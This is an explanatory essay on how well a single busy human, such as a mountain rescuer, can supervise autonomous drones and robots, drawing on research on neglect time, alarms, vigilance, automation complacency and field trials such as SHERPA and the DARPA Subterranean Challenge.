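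A robot with a problem waits longer for help when its supervisor is free at irregular times. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who oversees several AI agents alongside other duties and whose availability in any period is random. If a rescuer's free minutes came at random, averaging one in 20, the robot would wait about 19 minutes on average, compared with about nine if one free minute came regularly every 20 minutes.

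An AI agent can avoid some of this delay by asking a question before it needs the answer and working on other parts of the task while it waits. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with more work it can do without the answer can benefit from asking sooner. A drone that has lost its position has less it can usefully do while it waits. Every question also competes for the same person's attention, so an agent that asks about something it could have looked up may delay another agent that does need the person.

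Companies with dedicated staff can shorten waits by sharing requests among them. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 driverless cars, or roughly 43 cars each. This ratio is not enough to work out the cars' neglect time, which also depends on how often assistants intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed that frequency. Still, when one assistant is busy, another may be free, whereas a rescuer working alone has nobody to pass a request to.

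### Why glances miss emergencies

Some faults leave only a short time to act. Suppose that a drone starts drifting towards a rock face and will hit it in 90 seconds, and that the rescuer looks briefly at the tablet every 15 minutes. The chance that a look falls within those 90 seconds is

90 seconds / 900 seconds = 0.10.

The rescuer would therefore miss nine out of ten such emergencies. To be sure of catching them all, the rescuer would have to look every 90 seconds, or 160 times in a four-hour search instead of 16. Olsen and Goodrich described the same weakness in a security system that shows a guard each camera in turn for an equal time. A fast intruder can easily get past a camera between views.

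Glances work much better for slow faults. If the thermal camera fails and there is still an hour to search the gully again, the rescuer will look at the tablet about four times in that hour. They may misread the blank picture, but they will have had a chance to see it.

### Why alarms interrupt too often

An alarm removes the need to look at the right moment. Its weakness is that real faults are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that the software checks the drone regularly and that one check in 200 coincides with a real fault. The alarm catches 95% of faults and also sounds on 5% of the checks when nothing is wrong. In 20,000 checks, the results would be:

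| | Real fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 95 | 995 | 1,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 18,905 | 18,910 |
| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, about 9%, are real. If the software checks once a minute, a four-hour search with one drone produces about 13 alarms, 12 of them false.

To answer an alarm, a rescuer treating a casualty may have to let go of a dressing, take off a glove and find the tablet. With these numbers, answering is worthwhile only if ignoring a real fault would do more than about 11 times as much harm as stopping to check. Losing a drone is unlikely to be that much worse than interrupting treatment for serious bleeding, so ignoring the alarm may be sensible. But the same sound might mean that the drone is about to fall on someone, and the rescuer can't tell without checking.

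Repeated approval requests from AI agents can also erode scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A rescuer might similarly start to silence alarms without looking. That would be worse than deciding case by case whether to check, because the habit could continue after the casualty was safe and the rescuer had time to look.

Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every fault, only about 9% of alarms would be real. Filtering out nine in ten false alarms would raise that share to about half, if the filter kept the real ones. A more reliable drone lowers the share. If only one check in 2,000 coincided with a fault, about 1% of alarms would be real. This resembles Bainbridge's final irony, since people have little reason to believe an alarm from a machine that seldom fails.

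### When the assumptions fail

These examples assume that faults occur at random, that neglect time is fixed and that the rescuer can take over immediately. None of these assumptions is quite true in the mountains, and most of the errors make the rescuer's situation look better than it is.

In the earlier storm example, faults were not random, because five out of eight happened during the storm. If the rescuer looks at the tablet every 15 minutes in calm weather but every 45 minutes in the storm, the chance of catching a 90-second emergency falls from 10% to

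(3/8 × 0.10) + (5/8 × 0.033) = 0.058,

or about 6%. A storm can also produce more false alarms. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a security system that selects the cameras showing the most movement and, in a windstorm, keeps showing the guard waving trees.

Several drones may also need help at once, which average workloads do not show. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports how long single robots worked alone and how long a person then spent helping them. On one task, the figures were 2,472 and 21 seconds, which would give a fan-out of more than 100 robots per operator. Ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but the paper warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators helping automated vehicles, requests went unattended for longer on average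 as the number of requests grew.

Neglect time varies with the terrain and with the person. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a robot at a random spot and timing how long it made progress, but this consistently overestimated how long people left robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to solve a problem. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Because the simulated robots never crashed, they expected people to trust real robots less and intervene sooner.

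Even a correct average neglect time can be misleading. Suppose a drone's neglect time is five minutes in half of all cycles and 15 minutes in the other half. A rescuer who returns every 10 minutes would match the average, but the drone would be past its limit for about a quarter of the mission.

A rescuer also needs time to take over. Crandall and colleagues show a robot's performance continuing to fall while the person works out what state it is in. People may also wait on purpose. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) left a robot stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. If a rescuer needs 30 seconds to understand the problem and act, they must notice a 90-second emergency within its first 60 seconds, and the chance that a glance comes in time drops from one in ten to one in fifteen. Cummings and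 Mitchell's operators, who were already at their screens, took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone to sending it a solution. At that pace, a rescuer would have less than nine seconds to notice the emergency and get the tablet out of the rucksack.

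## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, divided attention and taking over

Neglect-time calculations assume that a rescuer who looks at the tablet will see the fault, understand it and take over at a predictable speed. Psychologists have tested parts of that assumption since the 1940s, mostly with volunteers in front of a screen.

### Watching for rare signals

Norman Mackworth began laboratory experiments on monitoring for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. His volunteers sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about one in six of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

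People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit. It matters less for a busy rescuer than for a second person who stays at the van and watches the drones all day.

### Complacency

Raja Parasuraman's laboratory in Washington tested people who, like busy supervisors, had other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first experiment in more detail.

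In that experiment, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and transferred fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for them. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer was off centre and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

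For some participants, the software consistently caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For the others, it alternated between these two levels. People with the alternating software soon found more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the consistent software kept missing many more. According to the 1993 paper, the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. The researchers then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the final session. People who had used the consistent software improved, but still did worse than the others.

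The most important result for a busy supervisor is that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the software was consistent. Automation complacency, which is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right, appeared when they had something else to attend to.

The usual definition does not quite fit the data, however. Software that caught only 9 of 16 faults was hardly "usually right", yet its users were as complacent as those whose software caught 14. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an early idea of how reliable a machine is and stop revising it if nothing changes, but keep revising it if the reliability varies.

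The participants who monitored better also did just as well as the others at steering and managing fuel, so they had not taken attention away from those tasks. The complacent group therefore probably had enough time to look at the gauges but expected to gain little from it. This is mildly encouraging, because a designer can change expectations more easily than workload. But all three tasks shared one 14-inch screen, where checking a gauge took only an eye movement. A rescuer has to stop climbing and get out a tablet, so lack of time may be a bigger obstacle than it was in the laboratory.

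Complacency can do more harm when the machine misses more faults. The alternating software caught an average of 11.5 faults in 16, and once its users had settled in, they found at least 80% of the other 4.5, for a combined total of about 15.1, or 94%. The better of the two consistent programs caught 14 by itself, so its users would have had to find 55% of the remaining two to match that total. Software that caught 99% of faults would beat both combinations even if its user never looked. That advantage would disappear if the software shut down completely, as the experiment's software did in the last 20 minutes.

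People who only had to watch the gauges did well, while Mackworth's volunteers got worse, although both groups had signals to detect every few minutes. One possible reason is that a gauge showed its fault for ten seconds, while the double jump of Mackworth's clock hand was over in an instant. A busy supervisor who only glances at the screen depends even more on signals that stay visible.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also covered automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. The review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second rescuer looking at the same tablet may therefore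 be less of a safeguard than a rescue service would hope.

### Slow recovery

A person who notices that a machine has failed may still be unable to take over its work. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions from stored rules, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less because they receive decisions instead of making them.

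In Parasuraman's experiments, complacency arose only when participants had other tasks. Endsley and Kiris's participants lost track of the situation even though navigation was their only task. Giving rescuers more time to watch the drone would therefore not necessarily prepare them to take over from it. They might also need to make some of its decisions during the search. SHERPA's rescuer stays partly involved by choosing which region to search, but the software plans the route, so the rescuer would have to plan it after a failure.

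Some tasks are easy to resume. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one of three flight tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance after the handover, even when they repeated the cycle four times. Participants later reported only some of the small irregularities in the automated task: 50% for steering, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel. This suggests that they had not watched it closely, though some may have noticed more and forgotten by the time the researchers asked. Keeping a target centred requires little knowledge of what happened earlier, because the error is visible on the screen. Steering a drone away from a rock is similar. Working out which parts of a valley it has actually searched is more like the fuel task, because the current state depends on earlier events that the person did not follow.

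### The lumberjack effect

People may recover worse from an automation failure when the machine had been doing more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that they and others published in 2014, which combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation ("DOA"). A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it goes beyond gathering and interpreting information to choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers named the pattern they found the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

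The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 (more automation always goes with a lower score) to 1 (more automation always goes with a higher one). The averages were:

| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Number of experiments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
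| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation generally made routine work better and somewhat easier, but people knew less about what was happening and coped worse after a breakdown. The trade-off was steepest in six experiments where the machine went from interpreting information to choosing an action, as a drone does when it chooses its own flight path. In those experiments, the correlation between automation and performance was 0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure seems to come from only two of the six.

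The correlations do not show how large the gains and losses were. The analysts ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. A rescue service would need the sizes to judge whether more autonomy is worthwhile. Suppose that a more autonomous drone saves ten minutes on each search without a fault and adds two hours to each search with one. It then saves time overall if fewer than one search in 13 has a fault (ten minutes saved on each of 12 searches equals the two hours lost on the thirteenth). If the loss were ten hours, which would also be compatible with the lumberjack effect, the limit would be one in 61.

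### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubted that these results applied to professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In routine work, more automation went with better performance in one of the four, worse performance in another and no reliable difference in the other two. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no reliable effect.

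*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a simulator that reproduced a full nuclear control room. The crews carried out test procedures using a computerised system whose degree of automation ranged from none to high. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling a failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

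Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working, and a system that helps people manage faults might well help them with a faulty valve. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and handling failures. The operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of touch did fit the lumberjack effect.

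The objection about the valve is weaker for rescue, where software can also work as designed on bad information. If a thermal camera fails, for example, the software may still mark a gully as searched. A supervisor has to deal with that kind of fault as well as with software that stops. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is evidence about such faults, though the procedure system did not mislead the crews in the way that a false "searched" mark would.

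The number of crews is a more serious problem. Eight took part, and each worked with every degree of automation. If heavy automation doubled the chance of mishandling a fault from 25% to 50%, eight attempts at each level would produce, on average, two failures with little automation and four with a lot, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Measuring the same crews repeatedly and scoring their performance in finer steps would help, but a finding of "no significant difference" still does not rule out a large one. Each crew also faced a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so only the first can have been much of a surprise.

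The experiments don't settle whether the trade-off applies to professionals. The professionals' results are more realistic than the students', but they are less consistent and too few to show that expertise removes the trade-off. The nuclear experiment may be less relevant to a busy rescuer than the student experiments, because its three-person crews had no task besides running the plant. A mountain guide who is almost a beginner with drones and operates them during other work has more in common with the students.

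Partly automated cars also leave ordinary people with attention to spare. Vasta and Biondi (2025) reviewed studies of these cars in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, and the evidence was mixed here too. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some studies found that the automation changed drivers' workload for the worse, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

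### Supervising robots during another task

In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two simulated ground vehicles that drove themselves on separate routes during a search mission. Between interventions, participants counted people, bags and other objects in photographs, a task added to distract them. The simulation paused five times per mission while participants answered questions about what each vehicle was doing, what that meant and what it would do next.

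Participants averaged 22 points out of 30 on these questions, so they still knew a fair amount about the vehicles while dividing their attention. After reviewing their first mission with a researcher, they averaged 24 on a second one. Every participant had a review, so the small improvement may have come from practice. The vehicles were also easier to supervise than they would be in the mountains. Both camera feeds were on a large monitor in front of the participant. A vehicle that met a serious obstacle stopped and sent a request for help by text and sound, which a drone with a dead camera would not send if it could not detect the failure.

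*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to SHERPA's premise. It took place at Duke University in a room of about nine by seven metres, filled with tables, chairs and boxes that blocked the view. A robot dog went ahead and scanned ten tables, five of which turned out to need a visit. Thirty participants followed on foot and worked on a word puzzle at each of those five for 30 to 60 seconds while the robot carried on exploring. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were in a hazardous place such as a collapsed building.

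Half of the participants saw the robot's position and planned path on a phone map. The other half wore augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view. In the glasses, a red ball floated above the robot and remained visible through obstacles, arrows on the floor showed the robot's route, and a small map stayed in one corner. Three times, as participants walked between tables, the researchers stopped the robot, blanked the display and asked six questions. Three were about the robot and three about a hazard: a toy car that drove across the participant's path, an overhead table they would have to duck under, or a person who walked in while looking at a phone.

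At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with a phone. The glasses did not help people understand what the robot was doing or anticipate what it would do next. They also made no significant difference to people's answers to any of the nine questions about hazards.

Eye tracking suggests why. Both groups looked at the room itself for about 30% of the time. People with phones spent 65% of their looking time on the phone, while people with glasses spent 35% on the small map and another 28% on the graphics overlaid on the room. The glasses group was also somewhat more confident of noticing unexpected changes, although that difference could be chance. If it is real, a rescuer wearing glasses might stop checking for loose rock without being any better at seeing it.

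Even the advantage in locating the robot, 13 against 7, is less certain than it looks. It came from one of three questions about perceiving the robot, and the other two showed no significant difference. Qu and colleagues thought that one of those two was too easy, and that people could hear the robot nearby during the other. The probability of a gap that large by chance was 0.02, just above the 0.017 threshold that a common correction for testing three questions would set. A broader analysis of all the answers also favoured the glasses for perceiving the robot, so the effect is probably real.

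A researcher drove the robot, which was not autonomous, along a set route on a fixed schedule so that every participant faced the same situation. It never got lost or broke down, so the experiment tested whether people noticed and understood what the robot was doing, but not whether they could decide how to respond to a fault or act in time. No group worked without a robot, so the results do not show whether having one made people worse at noticing hazards, which a rescue service would want to know before choosing between displays. If it did, and the glasses and the phone distracted people equally, the comparison between them would have given the same results.

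### When the number of drones changes

A busy supervisor's workload also changes quickly when drones land to recharge or several need help at once. Hunt and colleagues tested how a change in swarm size affects the next few seconds of work. They showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

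When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people rated their workload the same as or higher than when the number had not changed. When the number rose slightly, they rated their workload the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues thought that effort from the larger swarm carried over after a small decrease, and that a small increase let people ease into a larger swarm. These differences shrank or disappeared with changes of eight or more drones. The researchers suspected that a big enough change makes people start afresh. Accuracy changed little after small steps, but fell after larger increases and rose after larger decreases.

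A simpler possible explanation for the small changes is that someone who has just rated their workload as five may choose a number near five again, whatever the next clip demands. This would keep ratings high after a decrease and low after an increase, and would have less effect when the next swarm was obviously different. The paper reports no significance tests for these patterns, and some participants said they felt relieved when there were fewer drones.

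If the residue is real, landing one of three drones during a difficult climb might not relieve the rescuer immediately. But participants in this experiment only watched the drones and never had to make decisions about them. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

### Rare failures, real stakes and long use

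Researchers need failures to study, so they cause them far more often than anyone would accept in a working machine. A participant using the more reliable version of the consistent software in Parasuraman's laboratory had 20 faults to catch in the first 100 minutes. If drones had a fault on one rescue in 20, as in the earlier illustration of a volunteer's practice, a member of the Italian rescue service would take about 80 years to encounter 20 faults. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so an average over 20 faults can overstate how alert a rescuer would be.

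Researchers can get around this by giving each participant one unexpected failure, but they get only one answer per person. They would need about 96 participants for each design compared to estimate the share of people who notice the failure, with a margin of error of ten percentage points either way. Recruiting that many students or online volunteers is feasible, but recruiting that many mountain guides or nuclear crew members is much harder, which helps explain why the most realistic experiments have the least certain results.

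Laboratory failures also tend to come at random, so participants can learn how often a machine fails but not when. Real failures have causes, so a guide who takes the same drone up the same valleys for several seasons might learn that it struggles near one ridge in a west wind and check it there. The experiments may therefore underestimate experienced supervisors. They may also underestimate complacency, because 20 minutes of steady performance was enough to produce it, and a rescuer might see steady performance for years.

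The participants' other tasks had no real consequences either. Nobody was harmed if a volunteer left a word puzzle to look for the robot, and a missed gauge fault corrected itself after ten seconds. In a real search, a rescuer could check the drone more often for fear of losing it, or stop checking it altogether because a casualty is bleeding. How people divide their attention between two pretend tasks is weak evidence about which would happen.

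## Trials of rescue robots with a single human supervisor

Trials of working rescue systems are closer to a real search than experiments with gauges and word puzzles are. SHERPA's engineers tested their software in simulation and on a mountain pass. Larger projects in Australia and the United States had one person supervise a team of robots outdoors and recorded what that person did when the robots had problems.

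### From a sketchy command to a flight path

SHERPA's software had to turn a few words or marks on a map into complete flights. Bevacqua and colleagues built it around the steps in standard search manuals. In these manuals, someone first chooses the area to search, then divides it into parts, picks a flight pattern for each part and decides the order. The searchers then follow the patterns and mark the position of anyone they find. In SHERPA, the rescuer does the first two steps by marking circles and paths on a tablet map and giving each a priority based on how likely the missing person is to be there. The software can do the rest, but the rescuer may step in at any point.

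Suppose the rescuer marks several gullies and orders a scan without saying which drone should go where. A program that supervises the whole team fills in the details by comparing the costs of possible plans. For each area, it calculates

cost = cost of reaching the area + cost of scanning it − reward for its priority.

It adds these up, with a penalty if the drones would search the same ground or if one would do much more work than the others. The program chooses the plan with the lowest total. It has up to five seconds to plan while a drone is on the ground or hovering, but only one second while the drone is flying. If it finds no plan in time, the drone carries out a default task.

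Software for each drone then breaks its share of the plan into smaller steps, such as taking off, flying to the gully and scanning it. The scanning patterns come from a NATO manual for helicopter searches. A drone flies parallel tracks over a large area when rescuers have only a rough idea of where the person is, and an expanding square over a small area when they have a good idea. Finally, the software calculates a path around obstacles and a smooth movement along it.

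The rescuer can also give orders by voice or gesture. In the version Cacace and colleagues tested in 2016, a closed hand meant that the next gesture was a command, while an open hand let the rescuer use the arm as a joystick. If the rescuer spoke and gestured within about a second of each other, the software combined the two, so a gesture could give the direction and a word the distance. The software was about 92% accurate with gestures alone and 96% with speech as well, but these figures come from a test of recognition with deliberate gestures. It would probably make more mistakes on a slope, where a rescuer may also close a hand to grip a rope or be too out of breath to speak clearly.

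A small nudge to a flying drone needs no new plan, because the drone returns to its path. After a larger nudge, the software plans a new path and, if there is no longer enough battery or time, revises the drone's tasks.

The drone's planned position keeps moving along the route even during a small nudge, so the drone rejoins the route further on. If it flies at 5 metres per second and the rescuer pulls it aside for 20 seconds, it is off its planned path for about 100 metres. Somebody then has to consider whether its camera still covered that stretch.

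### How much the human added in simulation

In 2015 Bevacqua and colleagues tested the system in a simulated alpine landscape of 160 by 140 metres. Two drones had ten minutes to find 15 people. The map showed nine areas and nine paths where the missing people were most likely to be. The landscape contained nine useful clues and 21 irrelevant objects.

The researchers compared three ways of controlling the drones. Autonomous drones followed the plan without help, leaving it only to search around any relevant object they detected. Under manual control, a person flew one drone at a time with a joypad while the other hovered. With mixed initiative, the software flew both drones and alerted the person to possible clues, and the person could change the plan or take over a drone. Four people took part after two training sessions each.

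The researchers also varied the quality of the initial plan by placing some of the missing people outside the marked areas and paths. The average numbers found were:

| Share of people in marked places | Autonomous | Mixed initiative | Manual | Joypad use in mixed initiative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 11.25 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 31% of the time |
| 66% | 9.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 43% of the time |
| 13% | 2.6 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 53% of the time |

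These figures come from the paper's tables because the percentages in its text do not always match them. For example, the text gives the autonomous drones a success rate of 32% for the worst plan, but the tables' figure of 2.6 people out of 15 is 17%. One table also wrongly lists the mixed-initiative average for the best plan as 12.00, the lowest score in a range of 12 to 14. Another table gives 13.2, which fits the range and is probably the true average.

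Drones with a human partner found three times as many people as autonomous drones when the plan was wrong. When the plan was right, they found only about two more, a difference that could be due to chance. The autonomous drones found roughly as many people as there were in the places the plan marked. In the last test, only two of the 15 people were in marked places, and the autonomous drones found 2.6 on average.

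The human was therefore both most useful and busiest with the drones when the plan failed. In a real search, a wrong plan would, like a storm, add to the rescuers' own work as well as to the work of supervising the drones, since they would also have to rethink their own routes.

Frequent interventions make this worse. With the worst plan, users corrected a drone's path or flew it by hand an average of 6.8 times, about once every 88 seconds. If those interventions account for all the joypad use, each lasted about 47 seconds. A rescuer who is free for one minute in every 20 could manage at most one intervention in a ten-minute mission.

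Users might have gained much of the benefit while paying less attention. A user who realised that the people were elsewhere could mark a new search area in seconds and leave the flying to the software. Bevacqua and colleagues noted that users gave such strategic orders less often than they made hands-on corrections, but did not test how many people users would have found with strategic orders alone. That test would matter more to a busy rescuer than the comparison with manual control.

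The simulation made autonomy look better than it would be in the mountains, because the software detected every person who came within 30 metres and in view of a camera. The human also had favourable conditions, with full-screen video and no other work. Each average comes from only four or five runs, so the large gap under the worst plan is more reliable than the small gaps under the other plans.

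Cacace and colleagues' 2016 simulation used speech and gestures to command the drones, and added a third drone. Five expert users had six minutes to find six people in an area of 120 by 120 metres. They found an average of 3.9 people with two drones and 5.6 with three. The drones flew themselves most of the time, and the researchers concluded that a user could interact with them sporadically, as SHERPA required.

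The recorded times suggest that users' attention was less sporadic. With three drones, users spent an average of 108, 92 and 81 seconds on the individual drones and 76 seconds on all of them together, almost all of the 360 seconds available. This total could overstate their attention, because the tablet may have counted a drone as selected while the user was looking away. But although the drones did most of the flying, users still had to keep watching the video to spot each missing person, and then mark the position on the tablet.

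### Three minutes at the Pordoi Pass

SHERPA's engineers also took the system to the Pordoi Pass, 2,200 metres up in the Italian Alps. In *A Human Multi-Robot Interaction Framework for Search and Rescue in the Alps*, Cacace, Caccavale and colleagues describe a flight with one operator and two camera drones, the Green Wasp and the Red Wasp. The operator sent the Green Wasp to a location and ordered a scan, and the drone photographed the ground by itself. Meanwhile, the operator steered the Red Wasp over a neighbouring area with arm movements and watched its video. The flight lasted about three minutes, and the drones covered about 4,200 square metres without overlapping.

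*A Control Architecture for Multiple Drones Operated via Multimodal Interaction* (Cacace, Finzi and colleagues, 2016) also reports a real-world mission with two drones and one operator, which may be the same test.

The flight showed that one person on a mountain could direct one drone, the Red Wasp, by hand while another, the Green Wasp, searched alone. But the operator spent the attention this saved on directing the Red Wasp, not on a rescue. The researchers had not enabled the two features meant for a busy person: a bracelet that monitors the operator's physical state, and an interface that changes what it shows according to the operator's workload. They describe no fault that the operator had to notice or correct.

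The area searched was also small. At 1,400 square metres a minute, the two drones would need about 12 hours of flying to cover one square kilometre. In their 2016 paper, Cacace and colleagues envisaged searches of one to ten square kilometres in less than 15 minutes. The gap is large, even though the Pordoi flight was not a test of speed and included travel to and from the search areas. In a longer search, the batteries would also run out and the rescuer would have moved on.

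According to CORDIS, SHERPA planned five benchmarks based on real-world scenarios, with demonstrations on realistic sites. The project finished with a three-day review in Davos. IAI, the University of Bremen's artificial intelligence institute, reported that its own contribution was a rescue simulation built with a video game engine, and that the reviewers and partners gave "very positive feedback". This feedback is encouraging for the engineering, but it doesn't measure how well a rescuer could supervise the robots.

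### Robots with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested what happened when the operator of real robots was not allowed to help. The Australian trial grew out of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets, ropes and mannequins representing survivors. It used the robots of an Australian team that had tied for the top score in the final and come second on a tie-break.

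The researchers first studied records of four one-hour runs in natural caves. The operators had steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mainly to send them to new areas. This suggested that the robots might manage alone, so the researchers set up 12 half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane. Each run usually used three robots, drawn from tracked vehicles and four-legged walkers. Each course contained 16 objects.

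The runs came in pairs. In one run, the operator could set priorities, choose destinations or steer a robot by hand. In the other, the operator launched the robots and then had to leave them alone. The mission records show how many objects each run found within the time limit:

| Course and pair | Operator could intervene | Robots left alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
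| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they included two objects the operator reported just after time ran out. With either figure, most of the operators' advantage came from one pair of runs. An added obstacle had left a narrow gap on the second course, and the robots could not explore properly beyond it. One robot got through but did not generate a task to continue. The operator thought a little steering or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem.

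This is one of the more hopeful results for a busy supervisor. The robots detected no new objects for more than 12 minutes, so even someone who checked the screen every ten minutes could have noticed that the search had stalled. Fixing the problem would have taken seconds, but the supervisor would first have had to work out why the robots were finding nothing, since they could also have been searching empty ground.

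The other autonomous run on that course found 14 objects, twice as many, with the same software and layout. Luck clearly made a large difference, and six pairs of runs are too few to average it out. Luck also affected what the operators learned. The operator who watched the better run concluded that it was best to "just leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene. Someone who had watched only the worse run would have had good reason to conclude the opposite. A rescuer who sees a drone search a few valleys successfully could similarly trust it too much in the next one.

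Operators rarely needed to steer. In the runs where they could intervene, they did so for about two minutes out of 30 on average. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked under "directed autonomy", choosing their own movements while following the operator's tasks and priorities. They covered about 11% more ground this way than when left alone, and found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds.

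But managing the robots seems to have slowed the operators' other task, checking the objects the robots detected. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 31 seconds. They also rated the work as more demanding and more hurried when they could intervene.

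In one run, the operator could direct the robots, and one of them detected the mannequin survivor after 43 seconds. The operator first looked at the image more than ten minutes later and reported the find at 13 minutes 50 seconds. When the robots searched the same course by themselves, they took over four minutes to detect the mannequin, but the operator reported it at 7 minutes 44 seconds, about six minutes sooner than in the other run.

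A real rescuer would probably look sooner if the list of detections included a person. In the competition, a survivor scored the same single point as a rope, and nobody had asked the operators to check detections as fast as possible. The order of the runs may also explain part of the delay. In every pair of runs, the operator first directed the robots and then left them alone on the same course, so the objects were already familiar in the second run. The rules for the second run also stopped operators from correcting a wrongly identified or located object, so they had less to do for each detection.

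The robots' detectors raised many false alarms, so in runs both with and without intervention, an operator had to confirm each object before it counted. The score without intervention therefore does not show what the robots could do unsupervised. If the same robots reported directly to a mountain rescuer, the rescuer would have to sort through the false alarms or send people to look for survivors who were not there.

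A safety observer also followed each robot on the course, ready to press an emergency stop if it was about to damage itself or hurt someone. One operator said of these observers, "I can offload that worry to them." The observers stopped robots or recorded falls five times, twice when the operator could intervene and three times when the operator could not, which is too few to compare the two conditions.

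The two operators were experts with about 100 previous runs each, but even they did not always notice faults. One said that the only way to discover a failed motor was to get round to checking that robot and see that it had not moved. The same operator found that freeing one robot with the joystick left no attention for the others. An operator also recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over from the software had made robots roll over and break. A rescuer with little practice would be at least as likely to make a recoverable problem worse.

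### One commander and a large support team

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise 100 robots comes from a military exercise. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The exercise, the last in a DARPA programme on robot swarms, took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Small drones and ground vehicles searched the buildings for markers that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and a target to capture.

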